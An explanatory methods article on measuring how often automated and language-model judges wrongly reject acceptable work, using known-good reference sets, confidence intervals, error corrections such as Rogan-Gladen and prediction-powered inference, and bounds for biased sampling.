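# Using known-good reference populations to measure false rejections by AI judges

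## What a false rejection is and how known-good cases reveal it

A false rejection occurs when a judge rejects a case that meets the standard. The judge can be any automated system that accepts or rejects cases, such as a program that marks answers to maths problems, a model that screens loan applications, a detector that sorts human writing from machine writing, or a language model (an AI system that produces text) that grades the work of other language models. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable cases that the judge rejects. To measure it, researchers run the judge on cases they already know to be acceptable and count the rejections. Medical researchers test diagnostic tools in much the same way, by giving a new blood test to patients known to have the disease and counting how many cases it misses.

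AI developers use automated judges to score benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones the judge rewards. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, point out that a judge that rejects good work can lower a benchmark score or slow a model's learning. Outside the laboratory, false rejections harm people, such as a student whose own essay a detector flags as machine-written.

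### Judges and their verdicts

The simplest judge is a fixed rule or test, usually called a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes programs that extract a final answer and compare it with an answer key, and programs that run submitted code against a set of tests. A verifier is consistent and takes few resources to run, but it applies its rule literally. For example, a checker that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" because the key contains "1/2", even though they are the same number.

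*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) explains that a reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of text. Developers mostly use reward models to train other models. A language model can also serve as a judge without being modified in this way. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines this practice as giving a language model a rubric, or list of criteria, and asking it to apply the rubric to another model's output.

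Whatever the machinery, a verdict on a case has four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Case is acceptable | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Case is unacceptable | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false rejection rate uses only the top row:

false rejection rate = P(reject | acceptable) = false rejections ÷ all acceptable cases

The vertical bar means "given that". Statisticians more often report the complement of the false rejection rate, called sensitivity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's sensitivity as the probability that it marks a correct response correct, and its specificity as the probability that it marks an incorrect response incorrect. The false rejection rate is therefore 1 minus sensitivity, and the false acceptance rate is 1 minus specificity.

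People easily confuse the false rejection rate with the share of rejected cases that were good, which is calculated from the right-hand column of the table. Suppose a judge rejects 10 of 100 good cases and every bad case. Its false rejection rate is 10% however many bad cases there are, but the share of its rejects that were good depends on that number. With 10 bad cases, half of the rejects were good; with 990, only 1% were.

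### Why false rejections go unnoticed

After a judge accepts a case, people find its faults by using it. They learn, for example, whether a borrower repays a loan or whether new code works. A rejected case generally produces no such evidence, so a judge can wrongly reject good cases for years without anyone noticing.

Researchers who study lending and hiring call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released that defendant. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes rejected cases where the truth exists but is hidden from those where it never exists. A rejected maths answer is of the first kind, since it is right or wrong even if nobody checks it again. The second kind includes refused loans, which the applicants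 never get the chance to repay.

Checking AI-generated work would usually reveal a false rejection, but the rejection looks exactly like a failure by the model, so people have little reason to check. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) repair programs that no longer run or rebuild engineering software from a specification. They logged 28 defects in their own grading programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The team had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

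OpenAI found the same thing in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that it had already paid engineers to screen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI picked these problems because a model kept failing them, and the 59.4% counts flawed problems rather than rejected solutions, so it is not a false rejection rate. It does indicate how much of this error a widely quoted benchmark can contain. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal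 from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, some of them by overly strict tests.

### The method, step by step

Known-good cases get round the problem because the truth about them is settled before the judge sees them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the standard. Write down what makes a case acceptable before looking at any verdicts. Otherwise every awkward rejection invites an argument that the case was not so good after all.
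2. Collect cases that meet the standard, on evidence that owes nothing to the judge under test.
3. Run the judge blind and under its normal settings. It should get no hint that the cases are good, and it should have the same instructions, cutoff and time limit as in ordinary use.
4. Count the rejections and divide by the number of cases.
5. Read the reasons. Go through the rejected cases one at a time and find out what set each rejection off.

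The third step takes more care than it might seem to, because a language model's verdicts can shift with its settings. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports such a check on a language model that grades final answers, and gives the exact model, its reasoning effort, its random seed and its output limit. The test cases included correct answers with stray punctuation, extra spaces or different notation. The grader rejected none of the correct answers, and its only three errors were on empty answers. This suggests that the grader tolerates differences in punctuation, but the check did not cover correct answers written in somebody's own words.

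The fourth step also requires deciding how to count missing verdicts, because judges sometimes return no usable verdict. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), language models serving as judges left 9.7% of the items unlabelled, largely because their output did not follow the required format. If the working system treats a missing verdict as a rejection, a missing verdict on a good case should be counted as a false rejection.

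In an invented example, a company uses a language model to approve or block draft replies to customers. Two specialists, working separately, agree on 200 drafts that are fit to send. The judge blocks 18 of them, so its false rejection rate is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%, and its sensitivity is 91%. The specialists read the 18 and find that 11 quote a price without a currency sign, which the written standard allows but the judge evidently penalises. One change to the judge's instructions might therefore prevent more than half of the false rejections. The specialists also find that two of the 18 contain a real mistake they had both missed. Removing those two would give 16 ÷ 198, or about 8%, but rechecking the rejected drafts alone can only lower the rate. A fair correction would recheck the accepted drafts in the same way. The 9% is also an estimate from 200 drafts, so it has a margin of error.

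A real audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) follows the same course. The judge was a program that checks the output of scientific computing tasks, and the audit used cases that had played no part in tuning it. The judge rejected six of 400 valid cases, or 1.5%. In all six, it did so because the submitted surface, though geometrically the same as the expected one, used a different mesh, the net of small polygons that a computer uses to represent a shape. Knowing this cause is more useful for repairing the judge than knowing the rejection rate.

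### How a case comes to be known as good

The second step is the hard one, and there are five main ways to take it.

- By construction. Someone makes the case in such a way that it has to be acceptable. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) starts from the official answers to maths problems and rewrites them in equivalent forms, so that every rejection is certainly an error.
- By expert marking. For Dücker and colleagues, two practising investment bankers separately checked AI-made spreadsheets and presentations against 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The 1,633 criteria that the work met form a known-good set.
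- By earlier acceptance. A journal has published the paper, or a project's maintainers have merged the code.
- By later outcome. The borrower repaid the loan, or the new employee did the job well.
- By date. A text from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, cannot be ChatGPT's work.

Some of these routes give stronger evidence than others that a case is good. A rewritten fraction is certainly correct, but a published paper has only satisfied some earlier reviewers, who may have been wrong. The routes also select different cases, and a set of unusually easy ones will make the judge's false rejection rate look lower than it is.

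Independence from the judge is easy to lose without noticing. Benchmark builders routinely run a reference solution, the correct answer that comes with a task, through their own grader to see whether it passes. Liu and colleagues did so and found that this check can miss problems. Where the reference program had also generated the expected answers, the grader was comparing the program with itself, so the two agreed perfectly even when the program was wrong. The check also did not show whether someone who followed the written specification would pass. When the team solved the cases using the methods the specification prescribes, they found four tolerances that those methods did not meet.

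### Thresholds and names

Many judges produce only a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff that turns it into a rejection. The false rejection rate therefore depends on both the judge and the cutoff, and the same judge can have a much higher rate at one company than at another that uses a different cutoff.

*Automated item evaluation* (2026) illustrates how much the cutoff can affect the false rejection rate. Its judge estimates the probability that a draft exam question deserves rejection. At a low cutoff of 0.25, it caught 90% of the bad questions but also flagged 58% of the acceptable ones (44% in maths and 69% in English). The paper suggests that so low a cutoff may still make sense where new questions cost far less to produce than to evaluate. That seems right, since some false rejection is acceptable when good cases are easy to replace. The same reasoning doesn't extend to loan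 applicants, because a false rejection harms the applicant.

A team can also tighten a cutoff for the sake of training. The robotics project *VLAW* (2026) uses a reward model to judge from a short video whether a robot's attempt succeeded. The model's yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, so the team counts an attempt as a success only when the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false acceptances on 40 hand-labelled attempts. But raising such a cutoff can never lower the false rejection rate, and may well raise it.

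The names for these errors cause trouble of their own, because fields disagree about which class is "positive". Throughout, "positive" means acceptable, so that a false rejection is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi and Lee and colleagues follow the same convention. Many others reverse it:

- The makers of AI-text detectors look for machine writing, so their "false positive" is a human text that the detector flags. If human writing is what the reader wants to accept, that is a false rejection.
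- Credit researchers often code default as the positive class. A good borrower whom the model turns away is then a "false positive", and "sensitivity" is the share of defaulters that the model catches.
- Dücker and colleagues treat an unmet criterion as positive, and so their false positives are rejections of good work. The exam-question study does likewise with "reject".

The safest way to identify a false rejection rate is to check its denominator rather than rely on its name. A false rejection rate is the number of good cases rejected divided by the total number of good cases.

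### Why the rate cannot stand alone

A judge that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of 0%, but it is useless. In Lee and colleagues' extreme example, a judge with sensitivity 1 and specificity 0 marks every response correct, so the resulting score is 100% however bad the responses are.

Jain and colleagues took 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 language models write feedback to help the students fix them. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, giving the researchers known-good and known-bad items. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback, a false rejection rate below 4%, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same quarter or so of the invalid items.

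Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would have been correct about 92% of the time, slightly more often than one that recognised 96% of the valid items and 25% of the invalid ones, which would have been correct about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5-Pro was the exception among the 14 models. It caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. The study covers a single task and models no newer than 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about today's judges.

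Not all judges lean towards acceptance. Gupta and Joshi found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting good answers and model judges mostly by accepting bad ones, with exceptions in both groups. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, ran two reward models on correct solutions to school maths problems and on copies with altered numbers. One rejected 39.2% of the correct solutions and accepted 2.0% of the altered copies. The other made both errors often, rejecting 32.4% of the correct solutions and accepting 21.6% of the altered copies.

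For this reason a known-good set needs a known-bad set beside it, preferably with cases that are bad to different degrees. *AfterVibe* (2026) took 72 coding tasks on which a grader passed all the correct code, then ran the same grader on worse code. The grader passed 1.4% of the plainly wrong code and none of the code from before the programmer's change. Those results alone would have made it look nearly flawless, but it also passed 47% of the partial solutions.

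A single combined score can also hide differences in the two error rates. Dücker and colleagues tested a judge that opens and inspects the bankers' files. With Gemini 3 Flash, the judge rejected 6.8% of the criteria that the work had met and accepted 13.8% of those it had not. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it rejected about 16% of the met criteria and accepted about 3% of the unmet ones. On F1, the researchers' main summary measure, the two versions scored 0.864 and 0.849, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

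## How precise the measured rate is and what can be computed from it

In the invented example, the company's judge rejected 18 of 200 good drafts, a measured false rejection rate of 9%. Another 200 good drafts would have given a somewhat different count. We assume for now that the drafts are a random sample of the target population, which is all the acceptable drafts the judge will evaluate in use. (Real sets often are not, as *How the choice of known-good cases biases the result* explains.) The measured rate then differs from the true rate only by chance, and we can calculate how large that difference might be.

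### Margins of error

Researchers usually express precision as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The textbook formula is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. For 18 rejections in 200 cases, this gives 5.0% to 13.0%.

That formula is an approximation, and it is least accurate when n is small or r is close to zero, as r should be for a good judge. If a judge rejects none of 20 good cases, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though 20 verdicts can't establish that the judge never rejects a good case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals of this type are unreliable on small evaluations and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

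Wilson's method, which dates from 1927, keeps every true rate under which the observed count would not be surprising. With z = 1.96, the interval is

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 18 rejections among 200 known-good cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5.8% to 13.8%. A Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives the same figures to one decimal place. The audit of scientific computing tasks described earlier had six rejections among 400 valid cases, a rate of 1.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%.

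If the judge rejects none of n known-good cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false rejection rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no rejections is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 cases with no rejections and about 1% after 300.

A team needs roughly four times as many cases to halve the width of an interval. The company would need nearly 800 good drafts to measure a rate of 9% to within two percentage points.

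### When verdicts go wrong together

These calculations treat verdicts as independent. But test sets often contain several answers to the same question, and a judge may reject them all for the same reason. If a verifier can't parse fractions, and eight correct answers to a question all say 3/8, it will make eight errors because of one fault.

Survey statisticians account for correlated errors within groups with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. The correlation is 0 if an error on one case makes errors on the others no more or less likely, and 1 if the cases in a group are always either all judged correctly or all judged wrongly. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would measure the rate equally precisely.

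*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured ρ for rule-based verifiers of maths answers. Xin had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer each of 24,998 questions eight times, and found ρ to be 0.53 (interval 0.50 to 0.56). The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so 200 verdicts on 25 questions give about as much information as 42 independent ones. If the company's 9% had come from a set like that, its interval would run from about 3.5% to 21%. Collecting one answer to each of many questions is much better than collecting more answers to the same questions, which would hardly help because the verdicts on one question can never give more information than 1/ρ, or about 1.9, independent verdicts.

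Xin, as well as Gupta and Joshi, points out that part of Xin's correlation may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the form of the answers. The cause matters for explaining the errors but not for the margin of error, because clustered errors carry less information whatever makes them cluster. A more serious problem is that 0.53 is an average over very different kinds of answer, and over false acceptances as well as false rejections. The correlation was about zero for answers with units, 0.09 for answers with stray spaces at the end, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. At 0.09, the same 200 verdicts would carry as much information as about 121 independent ones. A team should therefore estimate the correlation in its own set, or calculate the interval by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. With only a few questions, even a textbook formula adjusted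 for clustering is unreliable, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

### Bad cases in the known-good set

A larger sample does nothing about mistakes in the set itself. Suppose a fraction e of the supposedly good cases are in fact bad. The judge rejects the good ones at its false rejection rate and the bad ones at a rate equal to its specificity, so

observed rate = (1 − e) × false rejection rate + e × specificity

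If 5% of the reference items are actually bad (e = 5%), and the judge wrongly rejects 4% of good items and has a specificity of 80%, the observed false rejection rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 80% = 7.8%. The contamination almost doubles the apparent rate, and just over half of the apparent false rejections are correct.

The observed rate minus the true rate equals e × (specificity − false rejection rate). The expression in brackets equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is Youden's J, a measure of judge quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Bad cases in the set therefore inflate the measured rate most for the best judges. A perfect judge would appear to have a false rejection rate of 5% on this set.

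If the company knew e and the specificity, it could solve the equation for the true rate. Even a rough limit on e is useful. If at most 5% of its 200 drafts are bad, and it knows nothing about the specificity, an observed 9% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4.2% to 9.5%, before allowing for chance. The equation assumes that the judge catches these hidden bad cases as often as ordinary ones. It probably catches them less often, because a mistake that two specialists missed is likely to be subtle, and in that case the bad drafts inflate the observed rate less.

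To estimate e, the company would have to recheck a random sample of the whole set, including accepted drafts. Agreement between the original labellers is weaker evidence. In a separate part of Xin's study, two people labelled the same 200 answers and agreed on every one. Xin calls this atypical for a task with real borderline cases and warns that the two may have shared a bias. By the rule of three, 200 agreements are also consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 1.5%.

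### From an acceptance rate to the true share of good work

Many teams measure a judge's errors because they want to correct a score that the judge produced. Suppose a judge accepts a share p of a model's answers, and the unknown share that are really acceptable is θ. Write q1 for the judge's sensitivity and q0 for its specificity. The accepted answers consist of good ones that the judge recognised and bad ones that it missed:

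p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0), and so

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J again. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity accepts 70% of the answers, then θ = 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 71%.

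The correction changes little here, but only because the two kinds of error offset each other. Lee and colleagues show that the raw acceptance rate equals the true share of good answers, θ, only when θ is (1 − q0) ÷ (2 − q0 − q1), which is two thirds for this judge. The raw rate is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it. If only 30% of the answers were good, the judge would still accept 41%.

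A known-good set supplies q1 and nothing else in the formula. That is still enough for an upper bound. The second term in the equation for p, the bad answers that the judge accepts, cannot be negative, so p is at least θ·q1, and therefore

θ ≤ p ÷ q1

In the example, at most 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 78%, of the answers can be good. The true share equals this bound only if the judge never accepts a bad answer. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used this kind of calculation to adjust code reviewers' decisions (see *Resubmitting accepted work to a blind reviewer*). Any uncertainty in q1 also makes the bound uncertain. If the 90% came from 200 good cases, the lower end of the Wilson interval for q1 is about 85%, and using that value raises the bound to 82%.

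A known-good set gives no useful lower bound on the share of good answers. A judge that accepted 70% of bad answers would produce p = 0.70 even if every answer were bad. Dividing p by q1 also provides a check. If p is larger than q1, the bound exceeds 100%, which would mean that the judge accepts bad answers more readily than good ones. Unless chance explains the result, it is more likely that the good answers in the set were harder for the judge to accept than the good answers under evaluation.

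### How many labels, and of which kind

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because q0 and q1 are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its variance, where n is the number of answers the judge marked, m1 the number of known-good cases and m0 the number of known-bad cases:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. In the example above, with 10,000 answers, the raw 70% has a margin of less than one percentage point. With 100 known-good and 100 known-bad cases behind q1 and q0, the corrected 71% has a margin of about seven points either way. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one success and one failure to the counts behind q0 and q1, and make a similar adjustment to p.)

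Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. The example is favourable because the judge's specificity is 70% and it accepts 30% of the answers, so the corrected share is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50%, the formula would give an interval about 21 points wide. In a test on real data, they used GPT-4.1-mini to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred on the website Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the human votes as calibration data. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

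A team can sometimes choose how to divide its labels between good and bad cases. For a reasonably accurate judge, Lee and colleagues prove that the interval is shortest when

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)] × m1

They suggest a pilot with about ten cases of each kind to get rough values of q0 and q1. In the running example, the rule gives a split of about 125 good cases and 75 bad ones, which reduces the margin only from 6.9 to 6.6 points. The gain is larger when the judge rejects most of what it sees. With p = 30%, the best split is about 47 good and 153 bad, and the margin falls from 9.8 to 8 points. This is because the judge's errors on bad answers distort the score most when most answers are bad. A team that has only a known-good set and a low acceptance rate should therefore label bad cases next.

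Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the share of bad work is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test for this. The paper treats failure as the positive class, so its "false positive rate" is the false rejection rate. Suppose the limit is 25% bad answers, and the judge has the same error rates as before. A model exactly at the limit would have 27.5% of its answers rejected. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly and ran the judge on 10,000 answers, it could approve the model when fewer than 26.8% were rejected. If it had estimated those rates from 75 good and 25 bad cases, the paper's formula would lower the cutoff to about 22.1%. The paper calls the resulting loss the "Oracle Gap". In this example, the largest part of the allowance comes from uncertainty about the false rejection rate, even with 75 good cases.

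### Prediction-powered inference

The same human labels could serve in another way. In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, people label a random sample of the very answers under evaluation, good and bad together, and the judge marks that sample too. The analyst then takes the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the share of good ones in the sample. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much the judge's verdicts should count:

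estimate = share of good answers in the sample + λ × (acceptance rate on the unlabelled answers − acceptance rate on the sample)

If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no such safeguard.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ does as well as any method can under their assumptions. For the running example, with 200 human labels and a judge run on 10,000 other answers, their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give these margins:

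| What people label | How the estimate uses the judge | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random answers | not at all | ±6.3 points |
| 100 good and 100 bad cases | Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.9 points |
| 200 random answers | PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate, which uses 10,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge, is slightly less precise than having people mark 200 answers. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to be more precise than human marking with the same number of labels, even in the best case, where half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

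PPI++ is not always the better choice, because it needs labels on a random sample of the answers under evaluation, which a known-good set is not. PPI also assumes that good answers are as common in the labelled sample as in the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't, because it uses only the judge's error rates on good and bad cases. Lee and colleagues simulated a test in which 50% of the answers were good while the share in the calibration data varied from 25% to 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout. A team should therefore use PPI++ if it can label the work it is evaluating. If it has to rely on labelled cases from elsewhere, it needs Rogan–Gladen, which requires the judge's error rates to be the same on those cases as on the new ones.

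### When the correction makes things worse

The correction divides by J = q0 + q1 − 1, so it magnifies every error when J is small. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, J is 0.2, and the division multiplies any error in p by five. In Chen and colleagues' simulations at those values, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested both methods on three comparisons between chatbots on Chatbot Arena, with 40 to 50 human labels for each and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide and gave almost no information.

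In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) describe a method that partly compensates for having few labelled cases. They estimate the share of failures and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the labelled cases make plausible. This makes the estimates steadier but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest where labels were scarcest.

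A shared calibration set can do more damage than a small one. Since q0 and q1 describe the judge, it is tempting to measure them once and use them for every model the judge marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives what happens if the judge in fact treats the models differently. When an analyst corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B's answers, the bias is

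[θ_A × (difference in q1) − (1 − θ_A) × (difference in q0)] ÷ J_B

where each difference is A's value minus B's.

Fiedler tested this on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge, Mistral Large, had a sensitivity of 98.8% on answers by the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% on answers by Gemma 3 12B, so its false rejection rate was about 1% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma. The judge saw only the reasoning, while the truth depended on the final answer, so some of the rejected answers may have been correct but poorly reasoned. Gemma was the better model by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. PPI++, with labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

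Fiedler recommends that researchers report J for each model and the difference in J between the two models, with intervals. These checks would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference included zero. Even so, the shared correction in maths produced a definite gap between two models that were practically level. Shared error rates are therefore a poor basis for a close comparison, even when the checks show no problem.

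The correction sometimes fails visibly. It returns more than 100% whenever p exceeds q1, and less than zero whenever p is below 1 − q0. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to several judges' accuracy under different conditions, and 30 of 35 corrected figures came out above 100%. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so chance does not explain them. The error rates came from a full set of cases but were applied to easier subsets.

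Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, ran into the same problem with very few labels. Four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a language-model judge decided whether each recommended item existed in a catalogue. For films, the correction put the share of invented titles below zero for three of the four models. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled examples of titles that were not in the catalogue. The estimate from real titles was also imprecise. The published figures imply that the judge rejected one of 40 real film titles, a false rejection rate of 2.5%, with a Wilson interval from 0.4% to 13%. But for three of the models, it rejected 2% or less of all their film titles. If a judge rejects 2.5% of real titles and a larger share of invented ones, it should reject at least 2.5% of any list, so the formula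 returned a negative number for these models. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result, which was sensible given how few labels the correction was based on.

### Setting a threshold from good scores

If a judge gives scores, a team can also use known-good cases to choose the cutoff, and so decide the false rejection rate in advance. Suppose the team is willing to reject a share α of good cases and has scores for n of them. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the k-th lowest as its cutoff, where

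k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean "round down". The judge then rejects any new case that scores below the cutoff. With 199 good cases and α = 5%, k is 10, so the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score.

This guarantee holds however the scores are distributed. It requires only that the next good case is exchangeable with those in the set, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank by score. The judge rejects it only if it is among the k lowest of the n + 1, and the chance of that is at most k ÷ (n + 1), which is no more than α. Here that bound is 10 ÷ 200, or exactly 5%. Ties can only make the rate lower. With fewer than 19 good cases, k is zero at α = 5%, and no cutoff carries this guarantee.

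The 5% is an average over all the known-good sets the team might have drawn. With one particular set of 199, the long-run false rejection rate will usually fall between about 2.4% and 8.4%. The team needs fresh cases to check the result, because the cutoff rejects nine of the original 199 by design, whatever the judge is like. Clustering weakens the guarantee, since an answer to a new question is not exchangeable with eight answers to an old one. Bad cases in the set have a milder effect here than they had on the measured rate. They tend to have low scores, which lowers the cutoff, so fewer good cases are rejected but more bad ones are accepted.

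The guarantee covers only good cases and does not limit how many bad cases score above the cutoff. In Ravikumar's study, the four models stated their confidence in each recommendation on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ravikumar set cutoffs using only items that were really in the catalogue. Across four choices of α, the cutoffs changed the share of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points, because the models' stated confidence did not separate real items from invented ones.

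## How the choice of known-good cases biases the result

The margins of error above assume that the known-good cases are a random sample of the target population, but they seldom are. People build a known-good set from whatever good cases they can get, and how those cases are selected can shift the measured false-rejection rate much further than chance does. Collecting more cases in the same way narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias.

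Suppose a tutoring website uses a program to mark maths answers. Pupils type 60% of the correct answers and photograph the other 40%. To test the program, the staff collect 400 correct answers, all typed because those are easier to copy. The program rejects 20 of them, or 5%.

### Bounds on the true rate

Write s for the share of all acceptable cases that are of the kind the set represents, f for the judge's false rejection rate on that kind, and g for its rate on the rest. Then

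true rate = s × f + (1 − s) × g

If the program wrongly rejects 20% of photographed answers, which make up 40% of acceptable answers, and 5% of the rest, the true rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. That is more than double the 5% measured on a set without photographed answers. The measured rate is right only if the set represents every kind of acceptable case or the judge wrongly rejects both kinds equally often.

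The staff don't know g, but it must lie between 0% and 100%, so

s × f ≤ true rate ≤ s × f + (1 − s)

For the website, this gives a range of 3% to 43%. Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single figure. The range is 1 − s wide, or 40 percentage points here, however many typed answers the staff collect. The Wilson interval for 20 rejections in 400 is 3.3% to 7.6%, so allowing for chance widens the range only to between 2% and 45%.

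A small sample of the missing kind of case can narrow the range more than any number of extra typed answers. Suppose the staff pick 50 correct photographed answers at random, and the program rejects ten. The Wilson interval for g is then 11% to 33%. With the typed rate held at 5%, the overall rate lies between about 7.5% and 16%. The 50 photographs have cut the width of the range from 40 points to about nine.

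Outside knowledge about the missing cases can also narrow the range. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* applies this idea to training a lending model. The method gives each refused applicant a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model on the worst case within it. Without such knowledge, that range is 0 to 1. The narrower the range, the closer the trained model must be to the one that complete data would have produced.

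### How cases enter the set

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they have examples of only one class. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a search for proteins that belonged in a specialised database. The database already listed over 4,000 proteins, but there were no confirmed examples of proteins that didn't belong, because a protein outside it might be irrelevant or might not have been added yet.

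Elkan and Noto assumed that the listed proteins were "selected completely at random", meaning that every protein that belonged in the database had the same chance, c, of being listed, whatever its features. This is ideal for a known-good set, because the set is then a random sample, as the margins of error require. If the website's staff chose one in every hundred correct answers at random, c would be only 1%, but the set would represent all the correct answers, so s would be 100%.

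Even when this condition holds, it may not be possible to work out what share of all cases are good. If the known-good and unlabelled cases come from a single sample, that share is the labelled fraction of the sample divided by c, the probability that a good case is labelled. But people usually collect known-good cases separately, and Elkan and Noto point out that the share can't then be recovered from the two collections alone.

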